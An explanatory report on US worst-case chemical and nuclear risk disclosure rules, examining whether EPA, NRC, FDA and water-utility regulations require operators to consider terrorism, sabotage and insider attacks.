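# Terrorism and sabotage in worst-case risk scenarios

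## Worst-case disclosure and the question of deliberate harm

Some industrial sites hold enough of a toxic or flammable substance to kill people living well beyond the fence. In the United States, the operators of many such sites must identify the most harmful release that could occur, estimate how far it would reach and how many people live within that distance, and report the result to regulators, emergency planners and, within limits, the public. A law that requires this is called a worst-case disclosure rule, and the event the operator describes is the worst-case scenario. Regulators usually set the assumptions, such as how much escapes and in what weather, so an event worse than the reported scenario may be possible.

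Legislators wrote many of these rules with accidents in mind. But an attacker from outside or an insider, meaning a person with authorised access such as an employee or contractor, could also release chlorine from a tank deliberately. Deliberate acts include terrorism, sabotage (deliberate damage to a plant, product or system) and the misuse of a dangerous material to cause harm. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Americans began to argue seriously about whether worst-case assessments should include such acts. Much of the argument has concerned the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulation known as the Risk Management Program (RMP).

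### What disclosure is for

Worst-case disclosure is most clearly useful for emergency planning. A fire service that knows which gas it may face, and how far the gas could drift, can decide beforehand whom to evacuate and whom to tell to stay indoors. In American towns, local committees of police, firefighters, health officials, journalists, community groups and plant representatives do this planning, according to *Homeland Security* (2003), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress.

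EPA also hoped that publicity would make plants safer. In *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (1996), the notice that created the program, the agency conceded that "regulatory requirements, by themselves, will not guarantee safety". It expected residents and local officials to also help, by learning what could happen and pressing the company to reduce the danger. EPA planned to collect the filings electronically so that anyone could compare a site with similar ones across the country.

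Some of this pressure did materialise, at least in the experience of Peter Sandman, who advises companies and government agencies on how to talk about risk. He recounts in *Worst Case Scenarios* (2004), a long column for practitioners, that managers who told their neighbours a disaster was too unlikely to worry about often ended up in contentious negotiations over how to reduce the chance to zero. Managers who dwelt on how terrible the event would be tended to hear the neighbours themselves point out that it was improbable. This is one consultant's testimony and he gives no counts, but it suggests that people learned of the filings and reacted to them.

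The third purpose does not depend on disclosure having any effect, because people who live within reach of a release have a claim to know that they do. Companies have often replied that the knowledge would only frighten residents. But Sandman cites research from the 1990s by the National Institute for Chemical Studies in which neighbours tended to become less afraid, and to think the worst case less likely, when plants told them what to do in an emergency and what the responders would do.

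### Hazard, likelihood and risk

Hazard is the harm that a source could do if things went wrong. Likelihood is the chance that they do go wrong, over some stated period. Risk combines the two, and the usual way to combine them is to multiply. Sandman illustrates the arithmetic with imaginary technologies, three of which are:

- one chance in a million of killing ten million people: 10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10 expected deaths
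- one chance in a thousand of killing ten thousand people: 10,000 × 1/1,000 = 10 expected deaths
- the certain death of ten people: 10 × 1 = 10 expected deaths

Multiplying probability by deaths gives the same result for all three technologies, but hardly anyone treats them as equal. The first will probably kill nobody and might kill ten million, so an expected toll of ten describes neither outcome. Sandman does not consider this reaction a mistake. He argues that most people think a given number of deaths is worse when they happen all at once in one place than when they happen singly over a year and across a country, and that a sane society may act on that view. If he is right, the size of the hazard deserves some weight beyond its effect on the expected number of deaths.

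A worst-case filing under the Risk Management Program describes the hazard and very little else. According to EPA, whose position GAO reports, the scenario does not consider what might cause the release. If a single tank loses its contents, the gas can drift just as far after sabotage as after the failure of a corroded weld, so leaving saboteurs out of the analysis need not change the distance, though it does change any judgement of likelihood. EPA's scenario covers only the largest quantity in a single vessel or pipe, and GAO pointed out that an attack on several tanks together could conceivably release more than this official worst case.

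The likelihood of accidents can at least be estimated from past records. Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* quotes EPA figures showing 147 reportable accidents at the program's sites in 2014 and 81 in 2023. If the number of sites has stayed close to the 15,000 of 2003, that is roughly one reportable accident a year for every 100 to 200 sites. Reportable accidents may be much less severe than the worst case, and their frequency doesn't show how often someone will attack a plant.

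### From Bhopal to the 1996 rule

In 1984 methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, escaped from the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. Sandman calls it the worst industrial accident in history, though its cause is disputed. The release was among the disasters that prompted American officials to act on chemical risk at home, according to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA’s Role in Emergency Planning and Notification at Chemical Facilities* (2017).

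Congress responded first with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986. Companies that store hazardous chemicals above set amounts (generally 10,000 pounds, or 500 pounds and sometimes less for those that EPA classes as extremely hazardous) must tell state and local emergency officials what they hold. The act also set up the Toxic Release Inventory, a public register of sites that handle certain toxic chemicals. Sandman finds it absurd that a catastrophic release led to a law about routine emissions. His criticism is fair to the inventory but not to the whole act, because its emergency-planning half covered sudden releases from the start. However, the act did not require companies to calculate how many people their worst release could reach.

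The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 filled that gap with a new section, 112(r). It placed a general duty on anyone handling extremely hazardous substances to identify hazards, run a safe facility and limit the effects of accidental releases. It required EPA to list the most dangerous substances and write rules for sites that hold more than a threshold quantity of them. It also created the Chemical Safety Board, an independent body that investigates accidents but cannot issue binding orders. Congress also required the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace safety regulator, to write a matching standard to protect employees, which OSHA published in 1992.

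EPA was slower. Congress had required the first rules by November 1993, but EPA published its list of substances in January 1994 and the Risk Management Program in June 1996, after five public hearings and more than a thousand written comments. Operators already covered had until 21 June 1999 to comply.

EPA has since tightened the program in 2017, undone much of that in 2019, and restored many of the requirements in 2024. In February 2026, EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposed cutting them back again. The proposal was still pending in August 2026, when the law firm Spencer Fane described it in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026). Its headings include safer technology, outside audits, floods, power cuts and the paperwork for welding, but not deliberate releases, although EPA cites site security as a reason for limiting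 what the public can look up.

A separate EPA rule, adopted in 2024, requires worst-case planning for spills into water. EPA has postponed by three years, to June 2030, the deadline for operators to file those plans, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Delays Clean Water Act Hazardous Substance Facility Response Plan Requirements* (2026).

### Who files, and what they file

A site must file if it has more than the threshold amount of a listed substance in a process, such as a single vessel or a set of connected ones. When GAO reviewed the program, the list had 77 toxic substances, such as ammonia and chlorine, and 63 flammable ones, such as butane and hydrogen. Most of the operators were not conventional chemical companies. Farming, farm supply, fertiliser and pesticide businesses accounted for 31% of the covered processes. Water and sewage works had 18%, the same share as chemical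 manufacturers, and food and drink businesses, many of them with ammonia refrigeration, had 11%.

Each operator submits a risk management plan containing a hazard assessment, a five-year accident history, a program for preventing releases and a plan for responding to them. The worst-case scenario is part of the hazard assessment, in what the regulation calls the offsite consequence analysis. The operator calculates how far a toxic cloud would travel before it thinned to relatively harmless levels, draws a circle of that radius around the site, and counts the residents inside.

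The circle does more than inform the neighbours, because it also helps to settle how much regulation a process attracts. EPA sorts processes into three levels, which it calls Programs 1, 2 and 3. The original 1996 scheme, which still provides the framework, looked like this:

| | Which processes | Scenarios required | Prevention duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | No accident with offsite effects in five years, and no members of the public inside the worst-case circle | Worst case only | Certify that no further steps are needed |
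| Program 2 | Everything that fits neither of the other levels | Worst case and less extreme alternatives | A streamlined program: hazard review, training, maintenance, audits |
| Program 3 | Processes under OSHA's standard or in listed industries such as refineries and pulp mills, unless they qualify for Program 1 | Worst case and less extreme alternatives | The fullest program, closely modelled on OSHA's |

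A company whose worst-case scenario reaches nobody avoids most of the work. This gives operators a reason to care about the scenario's assumptions, apart from what the neighbours may think of it.

Operators must revise and resubmit the plan every five years. It goes to EPA, the Chemical Safety Board and state and local emergency officials. The public can see most of it, but not business secrets or, under a 1999 law, much of the offsite consequence analysis.

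### The scale of the hazard

In March 2003, GAO put the number of covered sites at about 15,000. EPA estimated that 123 of them had more than a million people within the area a worst-case toxic release could reach. About 600 more sites had between 100,000 and a million, and about 2,300 had between 10,000 and 100,000. Roughly one covered site in five could therefore threaten at least 10,000 people.

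These figures overstate how many people any one release would harm. A real cloud drifts downwind and covers only a slice of the circle, so it would miss most of the residents counted. The worst-case method also gives no credit for active safety systems, which have to switch on or be operated, though many plants have them. However, the method considers only a single vessel, which could understate the harm. The count of 123 is best read as the number of places where a very large hazard is close to a very large population, not as an estimate of likely casualties.

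The 2003 figures are out of date. About 7,500 sites had left the program by October 2016, according to figures from commenters on an earlier EPA proposal, which EPA repeats in its 2026 notice. Of these sites, 1,998 no longer used any listed substance, 1,888 had closed, 1,215 had cut their stocks below the threshold, and about 2,400 gave another reason or none. A few presumably left before 2003, and new sites have also joined.

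The same numbers bear on whether the program makes people safer. More than 3,000 sites stopped using a listed chemical or kept less of it, as advocates of disclosure had hoped. GAO had noted that the thresholds also give owners a reason to hold less, since a smaller stock frees them from the rules. But EPA has asked sites leaving the program for little beyond a date and a reason, so nobody can say how many acted because of worried neighbours, to avoid paperwork, or for ordinary commercial reasons.

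### Sandman's objection

Sandman's column is mostly advice on how to explain a worst case without alarming people or fobbing them off. One of its 25 guidelines covers deliberate harm, whether by terrorists or disgruntled employees. Sandman writes that the American disclosure regulations "explicitly exempt intentional acts". He thinks this is a mistake and advises companies to acknowledge such scenarios even where the regulations let them discuss only accidents.

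His factual claim needs checking against the wording of the rule, since a regulation can exclude deliberate acts through a definition or a division of powers, without an explicit exemption. Even if he is wrong on that point, the larger disagreement remains, and it involves three questions. Should a worst-case disclosure rule cover deliberate acts, given that their likelihood is much harder to estimate than that of a leaking valve? If it should, how can a company or a regulator discuss the scenarios safely, when a map that helps a family plan its escape might also help an attacker choose a target? And is the operator who keeps the chemical responsible for preventing the harm, or the state, which is supposed to stop terrorists, or both?

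## Finding out whether a rule covers deliberate acts

Sandman's claim that the American regulations explicitly exempt intentional acts sounds easy to check, but no single paragraph of the Risk Management Program settles it. The answer depends on a definition in the Clean Air Act, on EPA's modelling instructions, and on whether some other agency has charge of security. Other worst-case rules can be just as scattered, so it helps to put the same four questions to each of them:

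1. How does the rule define the event that triggers its duties? The legal meaning of a word like "accident" may differ from the ordinary one.
2. Which causes must the operator consider? Some rules call for a study of causes, while others call only for an estimate of the consequences.
3. Which fixed assumptions cap the scenario? A rule may allow for sabotage in principle and still limit the release to what one ordinary failure could produce.
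4. Does another body have the duty to deal with attacks? If so, the regulator may have left them out on purpose, and the operator may have to assess them under a different law.

A rule can leave out deliberate acts at any of these points, and the remedy depends on which one. Only Congress can change a definition in a statute. An agency can amend its own regulation after public comment, and can revise its guidance more easily still.

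### What counts as an accidental release

The duties in section 112(r) concern accidental releases. As GAO reports it, the Act defines an accidental release as an "unanticipated emission" of a listed or other extremely hazardous substance into the air. This definition does not refer to intent, although in everyday English an attack is not an accident. EPA used the same definition in the 1996 regulation. When three commenters asked for changes or clarifications, EPA replied only that its definition was the statutory one.

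GAO set out two readings of whether the Act covers a release caused by terrorists. Such a release would arguably be unanticipated, which would bring it within the Act. On the other reading, it is not entirely unanticipated, because somebody intends it.

This objection depends on whose expectations count. The attacker expects the release, but the operator, who has to carry out the duties, normally does not. "Unanticipated" makes more sense as a way to separate sudden releases from a plant's expected emissions in normal operation than as a requirement that nobody thought of the event beforehand. Operators have to identify hazards in advance, and a leak surely remains an accidental release even if they identified the risk in last year's hazard review. If the word excludes only expected emissions, most sabotage falls inside the definition. However, EPA had not tried to enforce this interpretation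 when GAO reported in 2003, so it was still only an argument about wording.

### Whether the cause matters

EPA's short guidance *Must I anticipate a specific cause for the worst-case scenario* says that an operator working out the worst case for a toxic substance does not need to assume a cause, such as a fire or an explosion. The operator applies the assumptions in the regulation, and the expected cause does not affect the analysis. In the less extreme alternative scenarios, the operator may consider a cause but does not have to.

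That treats sabotage like any other cause, but EPA wrote the rest of the program with accidents in mind. At the more complex plants, for example, operators carry out a process hazard analysis, a step-by-step study of what could go wrong, which covers the hazards of the process, the layout of the site and the effects if controls fail. The team could consider what a hostile employee might do, but GAO found that EPA's regulations did not require sites to assess their vulnerability to terrorist attack, and that EPA would have to revise the regulations to require this.

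The notice that accompanied the 1996 rule does mention deliberate harm, in discussing how much detail operators should file. Some commenters wanted short filings because detailed ones could threaten plant security. EPA wrote that they "expressed fears of terrorism, thieves, and saboteurs". Others wanted full disclosure, including the hazard analyses and operating procedures. EPA decided to require only limited data, with the supporting documents kept at the site for inspectors. The reasons it gave were that much of the material was likely to be confidential and that outsiders would need time and technical expertise to judge it. It did not respond directly to the fear of saboteurs. In this exchange, commenters raised deliberate harm as a possible result of publishing the scenario, and nobody proposed including it in the scenario.

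The same notice contains an explicit exemption for classified information. The Department of Defense had pointed out that the draft had no provision for such information, so EPA added the exemption, a definition of the term, and a procedure for sending classified material in a separate annex to officials with security clearance. Neither the definition of an accidental release nor the instructions for the worst-case scenario contains anything comparable for intentional acts.

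Sandman is therefore wrong to say "explicitly" about the provisions that matter most here, but he is closer to the truth about how the program works. A company can meet the filing requirements without considering an intruder or a disgruntled employee, because EPA never required it to. The worst-case scenario still includes the company's largest tank, so a reader worried mainly about sabotage can find it there.

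### The assumptions that limit the scenario

Once a rule has fixed the quantity released, the speed of the release and the weather, the operator has little left to decide. In the Risk Management Program most of these assumptions are in sections 68.22 and 68.25 of title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations. EPA set them in 1996 as follows:

| | What the operator assumes |
|---|---|
| Quantity | The greatest amount in any single vessel or pipe, allowing for written procedures that limit how much it holds |
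| Toxic gases | For most gases, the whole quantity escapes in 10 minutes |
| Toxic liquids | The whole quantity spills at once, forms a pool one centimetre deep unless a barrier confines it, and evaporates |
| Flammable substances | The whole quantity forms a vapour cloud and explodes |
| Weather | A light wind of 1.5 metres per second and very stable air, in which a cloud disperses slowly |
| Safeguards | Passive barriers such as dikes and enclosures still work; active systems such as scrubbers and automatic shut-off valves do not |
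| Limit of the toxic zone | A concentration that nearly anyone could breathe for up to an hour without serious or lasting harm |

Some of these assumptions are severe. An operator may assume a wind stronger than 1.5 metres per second only if local records show that the wind never fell that low in the previous three years. The toxic zone extends well beyond the area where people would die, because EPA rejected a lethal concentration as the boundary.

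The assumption about quantity is much more lenient. EPA's first draft, in 1993, defined the worst case as the instantaneous loss of everything in the process. Hundreds of commenters objected that this was not technically feasible in a complex system and would tell the public nothing useful. In 1995 EPA proposed limiting the loss to a single vessel or pipe, and it adopted that limit the following year. It also considered adding whatever might drain out of connected equipment, but decided the calculation would be too complex.

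Operators must use a smaller vessel instead of the largest one if its contents would travel further, perhaps because they are hotter, under higher pressure or closer to the boundary. But they still count one vessel at a time, and EPA has told them not to add together two vessels separated by a closed valve. Their models also do not have to allow for several releases making one another worse, according to EPA's *Air dispersion models and accounting for multiple vessels*.

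Suppose that a site has three identical tanks, each holding 40 tonnes of the same listed substance:

- amount on the site: 3 × 40 = 120 tonnes
- amount in the worst-case scenario: 40 tonnes
- amount left out: 120 − 40 = 80 tonnes, or two thirds of the total

Leaving out the other two tanks is reasonable if the tanks fail independently. If each has one chance in ten thousand of failing completely in a given year, the chance that all three fail in the same year is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or one in a trillion. But this multiplication is not valid for events that could damage all three tanks together, such as an earthquake, a large fire or a deliberate attack. For such events, the chance of losing 120 tonnes may not be much lower than the chance of losing 40. This is the arithmetic behind GAO's warning about an attack on several tanks at once. However, three times the quantity need not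 mean three times the casualties, and the example does not include an estimate of how likely an attack is.

The cap can also affect how strictly EPA regulates the site. If the circle for 40 tonnes stopped just short of the nearest houses, the three tanks could qualify for Program 1, the lightest level, even though a release of 120 tonnes might reach those houses.

This is a little odd, because EPA recognises elsewhere in the program that vessels can fail together. When operators work out whether they hold enough of a substance to have to file, they add up the amounts in vessels that are connected, or so close that a release from one could lead to a release from another. But they count only one of those vessels when they calculate how bad the release could be.

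EPA has since invited comment on whether to count the entire quantity in one location or one process instead, and was particularly interested in small vessels that companies store together on pallets or racks, according to the consultancy Primatech. A copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile, which the site last checked for updates in February 2026, still sets the quantity at the greatest amount in one vessel or pipe.

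Credit for safeguards raises a similar difficulty. If a written procedure keeps a tank half full, the company may report half the capacity, as EPA's *Administrative controls considered when determining worst-case release quantity* explains in more general terms. A few commenters in the 1990s objected that people sometimes ignore procedures. EPA sided with the majority, who cited the good record of such controls at many sites, and it made exceeding the limit a violation unless the company revises its scenario. But that record comes mostly from employees who were trying to follow the procedure, so it is poor evidence about an insider who wants to cause harm.

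EPA was more careful about physical barriers. An operator may count on a dike only if it could withstand the event that broke the tank. EPA's examples of such events were earthquakes, storms and explosions. The cause therefore matters indirectly, because a barrier that would survive any plausible accident might not survive a deliberate act. An operator who considered only accidents could overestimate how much protection the barrier provides.

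### Who has the duty to prevent attacks

An agency that leaves attacks out of its rule may be relying on another body to deal with them. For chemical plants in 2003, there was often no such body. According to GAO, no federal law explicitly required them to assess their vulnerability to attack or protect against it. Hazardous waste rules did require about 21% of the sites in the Risk Management Program to take security measures, such as warning signs and either 24-hour surveillance or a barrier with controlled gates. But EPA told GAO that these measures were meant to keep out trespassers and wanderers, and might do little against a determined intruder.

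Coverage also varied between sites with similar tanks. A 2002 law required community water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their vulnerability to terrorist attack, while a factory using the same chemical had no equivalent federal duty. State and local rules added to the variation. New Jersey had criminal penalties for makers of toxic chemicals who recklessly let an unauthorised person access the chemicals, and Baltimore required chemical manufacturers to follow security rules set by its fire and police commissioners.

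After September 2001, EPA therefore considered whether it already had the power to fill the gap. Under the Clean Air Act, it might have amended the Risk Management Program to require operators to study their vulnerability to attack and include terrorism in the worst-case scenario. Alternatively, it might have relied on the general duty clause in section 112(r).

Using the clause would not have required a new regulation, because EPA applies it through guidance. The clause also covers extremely hazardous substances that are not on EPA's list, and it has no minimum quantity, so it applies to many places that never file a risk management plan. Its weakness was its lack of specific standards. EPA usually looks to industry practice to decide what an operator should have done, and in 2003 there were few industry standards for protecting a chemical plant against terrorists. A company accused of breaching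 the duty could fairly have argued that it was unclear what protection the duty required.

There were legal objections besides the dispute over the word "unanticipated". Congress wrote that operators have this duty "in the same manner and to the same extent" as under a similar clause in the workplace safety law, which OSHA enforces. The Department of Labor, of which OSHA is part, told GAO that it did not believe its own clause gave it authority over terrorism. If the two clauses extend equally far, EPA's would not cover terrorism either. This objection seems harder to answer than the one about wording, although the department's opinion would not have bound a court. The Department of Justice worried, more practically, that the Clean Air Act did not do enough to stop sensitive information from reaching terrorists.

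GAO concluded that EPA could reasonably interpret the Act to cover chemical security, but opponents could challenge that interpretation. The Congressional Research Service called EPA's authority unclear. EPA believed it could interpret the Act this way but decided not to because of the risk of litigation, and said new legislation would deal with the problem more effectively. In the meantime, it visited about 30 high-risk plants to discuss security, but the visits were voluntary and EPA did not track what the plants did afterward.

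EPA did not go so far as to say that it lacked the power to require security measures. But it never tested whether the general duty clause covers attacks, so it would be wrong to say that the clause plainly does. GAO's account is more than twenty years old, so anyone judging a site today would have to check for security laws that Congress or the states have passed since.

### The same questions for spills into water

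EPA's program for spills of hazardous substances into water also uses the phrase "worst case" but defines it differently. Under the Clean Water Act, the worst-case discharge from a site on land is the largest foreseeable discharge in adverse weather. The discharge need not be accidental or unanticipated. A company that has received threats, or has just dismissed an angry employee with access to the valves, could find it hard to argue that a deliberate spill was unforeseeable. But a company with no such history might well argue that sabotage is too unlikely to plan for.

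EPA's latest explanation of the program may encourage the second company. On 13 October 2026 the agency published a rule that postponed the plans and removed references to climate change from the regulation. It argued that too much attention to climate hazards could direct planning toward "highly unlikely events, rather than foreseeable scenarios" (quoted in the National Law Review). EPA was writing about the weather, so it would be a stretch to treat this as a policy on sabotage, but the wording suggests that the agency now reads "foreseeable" fairly narrowly.

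The program is more specific about causes than its counterpart for air. Operators must plan for a discharge in adverse weather, and must still consider floods and hurricanes where relevant to the site. The October rule dropped the explicit references to rising seas and more frequent extreme weather. Its other changes concern dates and environmental justice (whether a spill would affect communities already exposed to more than their share of pollution), so it does not change how the program treats deliberate discharges.

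The assumptions are much less settled than those for air releases. A site first checks whether it holds at least 1,000 times the reportable quantity of a substance (the amount whose release a company must report) and whether it lies within half a mile of navigable water or a channel leading to it. If both are true, it checks whether a worst-case discharge could cause substantial harm, which may involve modelling how the substance would move over land and then through water. EPA says it has not yet identified methods that can do this for all 296 substances and mixtures on its list. Until it does, two companies with the same tanks could describe quite different worst cases.

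The first of these checks, the 1,000-fold test, counts everything on the site, so it would include all three tanks in the earlier example. The test decides whether the company has to go on to the next step. It doesn't measure the spill, so the company's worst-case discharge is not necessarily the contents of all three tanks.

On security, the operator's main duty here is to prepare a response plan. Booms, pumps and telephone lists are useful whoever caused the spill, so a good plan would help after sabotage even if its writers hadn't considered sabotage. But a response plan doesn't show that anyone has studied how to keep an attacker out, and any duty to do that would be in other laws.

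These answers may change, because EPA has said that the underlying requirements may need further revision before the filing deadline. Sites that meet the criteria and are operating on 30 November 2029 will have until 1 June 2030 to file.

### Common misreadings

A rule that doesn't mention deliberate acts may still allow companies to discuss them. Under the EPA regulations, a company can include a specific cause in an alternative scenario, and it can submit more of these scenarios than the minimum. People sometimes mistake the omission for a ban, and Sandman comes close to this when he writes that the regulations let companies discuss only accidents. A company could therefore follow his advice within its filing, though whether it should publish the details is a separate question.

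A rule that mentions security does not necessarily cover attacks, though it is easy to assume that it does. The hazardous waste rules do not require operators to consider a determined intruder, and neither does EPA's 2026 proposal to limit public access, even though it cites site security.

The official notices can also cause confusion because they are long and much of the text summarises what commenters wanted before giving the agency's reply. In the 1996 notice, commenters expressed a fear of saboteurs, but EPA did not adopt it as a finding. The same notice describes the 1993 definition of the worst case, under which all the contents of a process escape at once. A reader who mistook that definition for the law would wrongly count the three tanks as 120 tonnes if they formed a single process.

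Finally, EPA warned against using the worst-case scenario as the sole or primary basis for emergency planning, though local officials may assume it is the event they should prepare for. EPA intended it mainly to start a conversation between the company and its neighbours. The filing does not cover what would happen if several tanks leaked together, so a fire service that wants to know would have to ask the company. Commenters on the 1996 rule noted that local planners can already request further information under the 1986 right-to-know act.

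## Laws and court rulings that bring attacks into the assessment

EPA never tested whether its chemical-accident rule covers attacks, but other American laws much more clearly require nuclear plants, food factories and water utilities to prepare for deliberate harm. A similar law covered chemical sites from 2007 to 2023. Courts have disagreed about whether a federal agency must discuss terrorism in the environmental review it publishes before licensing a nuclear facility.

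Most of the laws below go further than the Risk Management Program by covering attacks, but they do not provide for telling the neighbours what an attack could do.

### The design basis threat for nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, tells operators what kind of attackers they must be able to withstand. This description, called the design basis threat, has been part of the regulations since 1979, according to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*. It is roughly comparable to the fixed quantities and wind speeds EPA uses for accidents, because the regulator decides in advance how bad the event will be.

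The current text is in the eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. It covers theft of nuclear material as well as radiological sabotage, meaning an attack that could expose the public to radiation. For sabotage, the operator must prepare for:

- a violent assault, possibly using stealth or deception, by one group or by several at different entrances
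- an internal threat
- a vehicle bomb on land
- a bomb carried by boat
- a cyber attack

The members of the assault force have military training, automatic weapons and explosives, know which equipment to destroy, and are willing to die. They also have help from someone inside the plant, who may only pass on information, or may open doors, disable alarms and join the fighting. The internal threat is also listed separately, so an employee acting alone seems to count too.

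The rule covers combinations of these attacks, such as a vehicle bomb coordinated with an assault. In EPA's worst case, only one vessel fails at a time.

A neighbour can learn from the public text that the plant must withstand several armed groups, but not the number of attackers, the size of the bomb or where the plant's defences are weakest. The NRC classes such details as Safeguards Information, a legally protected category, and shares them only with people who need them.

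### Attacks that the plant does not have to stop

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 50.13 Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, which dates from 1967, exempts applicants for a reactor licence from having to include measures specifically to protect against an enemy's attacks or sabotage. The enemy may be "a foreign government or other person" (quoted from CustomsMobile's copy of the rule).

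The rule arose from a dispute about reactors at Turkey Point in Florida, which an opponent said would be exposed to attack from Cuba. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968). A power company shouldn't have to build its own air defences, but the rule's phrase "other person" could also describe a terrorist. If every terrorist were an enemy of the United States, the exemption would cover most of the design basis threat.

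The NRC avoids this result by treating the design basis threat as the most that a private guard force can reasonably defend against. The government is responsible for anything stronger. In practice, the division of responsibility therefore depends more on the attackers' strength than on their allegiance, which the guards may not know.

In 2007 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) turned security orders from 2003 into general requirements in *Design Basis Threat* (2007), but it left out attacks from the air. The Committee to Bridge the Gap, a citizens' group, had petitioned the NRC to include them. C&EN's *Nuclear sites need not plan for air attack* reported that the NRC refused because operators already had to limit the effects of large fires and explosions, and because the military and other federal bodies dealt with airborne threats.

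The NRC's new licensing framework for advanced reactors, published in March 2026, contains nearly the same limit as the 1967 exemption (CustomsMobile, *§ 53.110 Attacks and destructive acts*).

### Changes to nuclear security in 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its regulations, including those on security. The commission's resulting proposal, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), would still measure reactors against the design basis threat but would change what counts as a successful defence.

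At present, an operator must prevent significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of the spent fuel. The proposal would instead require the operator to prevent a release of radiation above certain doses, which the NRC already uses when it judges reactor designs and sites against accidents. One of them is 25 rem over two hours at the edge of the area the operator controls. The NRC has estimated that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island exposed a person at the site boundary to less than 0.1 rem. The comparison is therefore:

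- 25 ÷ 0.1 = 250, so the proposed limit is at least 250 times the estimated dose from Three Mile Island

This supports one complaint in the Union of Concerned Scientists' statement *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026). Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, objects that the rule would accept terrorist attacks with worse consequences than Three Mile Island. He seems right about what the limit would permit. But existing plants would not necessarily become that vulnerable, because the NRC expects them to meet the new objective by continuing to prevent core damage. They could also keep their present security programs.

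The proposal would have more effect on new designs. An operator who chose the new approach would look for "achievable target sets", meaning equipment that attackers within the design basis threat could disable, with a release above the dose limit as the unavoidable result. The amount of regulation would depend on the answer:

| What the analysis finds | What the operator must do |
|---|---|
| No achievable target set, even without guards or operators stepping in | Exempt from the rest of the main physical-protection rule, though some other security rules still apply |
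| No achievable target set, but only because guards, operators or detection systems would intervene | Follow the applicable parts of the rule and ensure that those measures work when needed |
| At least one achievable target set | Follow the full physical-protection rule |

The company would therefore have a stake in the assumptions, as with Program 1 for chemical sites. Outsiders can check a chemical site's distance against EPA's published method, but they could not check a conclusion about what a secret number of attackers might achieve and would have to rely on the NRC's review.

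The proposal would also drop the minimum of ten armed responders and let operators rely on police instead. Lyman warns that police may arrive late because they have other duties, and that they lack the training and resources to fight modern terrorists. An operator who wanted to rely on outside forces alone would need the NRC's prior approval. The protection this requirement offers would depend on what the NRC asked for before agreeing.

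The changes would also require each guard to take part in a full mock attack every three years instead of every year, although the plant would still hold at least one a year. The NRC would stop requiring repeat credit checks on people with unescorted access because it considers criminal-record checks and observation of behaviour better at revealing a problem. Some separate stores of spent fuel could switch to security rules that do not use the design basis threat.

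A few of the proposed changes weaken the requirements less than they appear to, or not at all. "Reasonable assurance" would replace "high assurance", but the Commission decided in 2016 that the two phrases were functionally equivalent. The Union of Concerned Scientists welcomes the tighter protection for certain fuels that could help someone make a nuclear weapon.

The NRC estimates that the whole package, which includes changes to drug testing, would save industry and government between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. It planned to publish the final rule on 11 January 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

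The NRC could make some decisions without waiting for that rule. In February 2026 it abandoned three planned rules on the security of spent fuel and waste repositories (Nuclear News, *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel*, 2026). In April the commissioners agreed that the NRC would stop leading mock attacks by 2028 and instead observe exercises run by operators (Nuclear News, *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026). The NRC has also proposed letting a requirement to study aircraft impacts on new reactor designs expire on 8 January 2027 (Nuclear News, *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO*).

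### Food factories and the inside attacker

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule *Mitigation Strategies to Protect Food Against Intentional Adulteration* (2016), published in the Federal Register, requires a company to examine each step in making, packing or storing each type of food, and to find the places where someone could do serious harm. The rule does not describe an armed group or specify the attackers' training.

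For each step, the company has to evaluate at least three things, which CustomsMobile gives in the wording of the regulation:

1. how severe and widespread the harm to public health would be if someone added a contaminant
2. how easily a person could get physical access to the product
3. how able an attacker would be to contaminate it successfully

The assessment "must consider the possibility of an inside attacker". A company that looked only at outsiders could conclude that a fence made an open mixing tank in its factory safe, but the fence would not stop a worker whose job is to stand beside the tank.

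The company uses the three factors to work out what could happen if someone attacked and how hard an attack would be, without estimating how likely one is. This avoids the main difficulty with putting terrorism into an ordinary risk calculation, but it also means the results can't show how much money a particular threat deserves compared with, say, salmonella.

The FDA limits the work by concentrating on large-scale harm. The eCFR defines a "significant vulnerability" as one that, if exploited, could reasonably be expected to cause "wide scale public health harm". If an employee spoiled a few packets out of spite, the harm would probably fall below this threshold, even if somebody became ill. The rule also largely exempts very small businesses.

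If the company finds a significant vulnerability, it must choose protective measures, monitor them and correct failures. It must explain in writing why it did or did not choose to protect each step. The eCFR's *Food Defense Measures* makes the assessment part of a written food defence plan. FDA inspectors can ask to see the plan, but the company does not have to publish it or send it to consumers.

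### Water utilities and malevolent acts

Congress rewrote the 2002 water security law through America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 300i–2. Community water system risk and resilience*, utilities serving more than 3,300 people must now assess the risk from "malevolent acts and natural hazards" and whether their pipes, barriers, treatment works and computer systems could withstand them.

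The phrase "malevolent acts" is broad enough to cover a burglar, a hacker or an employee, but the statute, unlike the food rule, does not expressly require an insider scenario. Congress left it to EPA to provide background information on the acts that utilities should consider. According to the text in PolicyRisk's *Title 42 The Public Health and Welfare*, that information had to cover acts that could substantially disrupt the supply of safe water or otherwise present significant health or economic concerns.

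Utilities had to submit their assessments to EPA under the earlier law (Congressional Research Service, 2021). The 2018 act requires them to send only a certificate that they have done one. The certificate identifies the utility and gives the date, but does not describe the weaknesses or the possible harm. The utility must keep the assessment for at least five years (U.S. Code, 2023).

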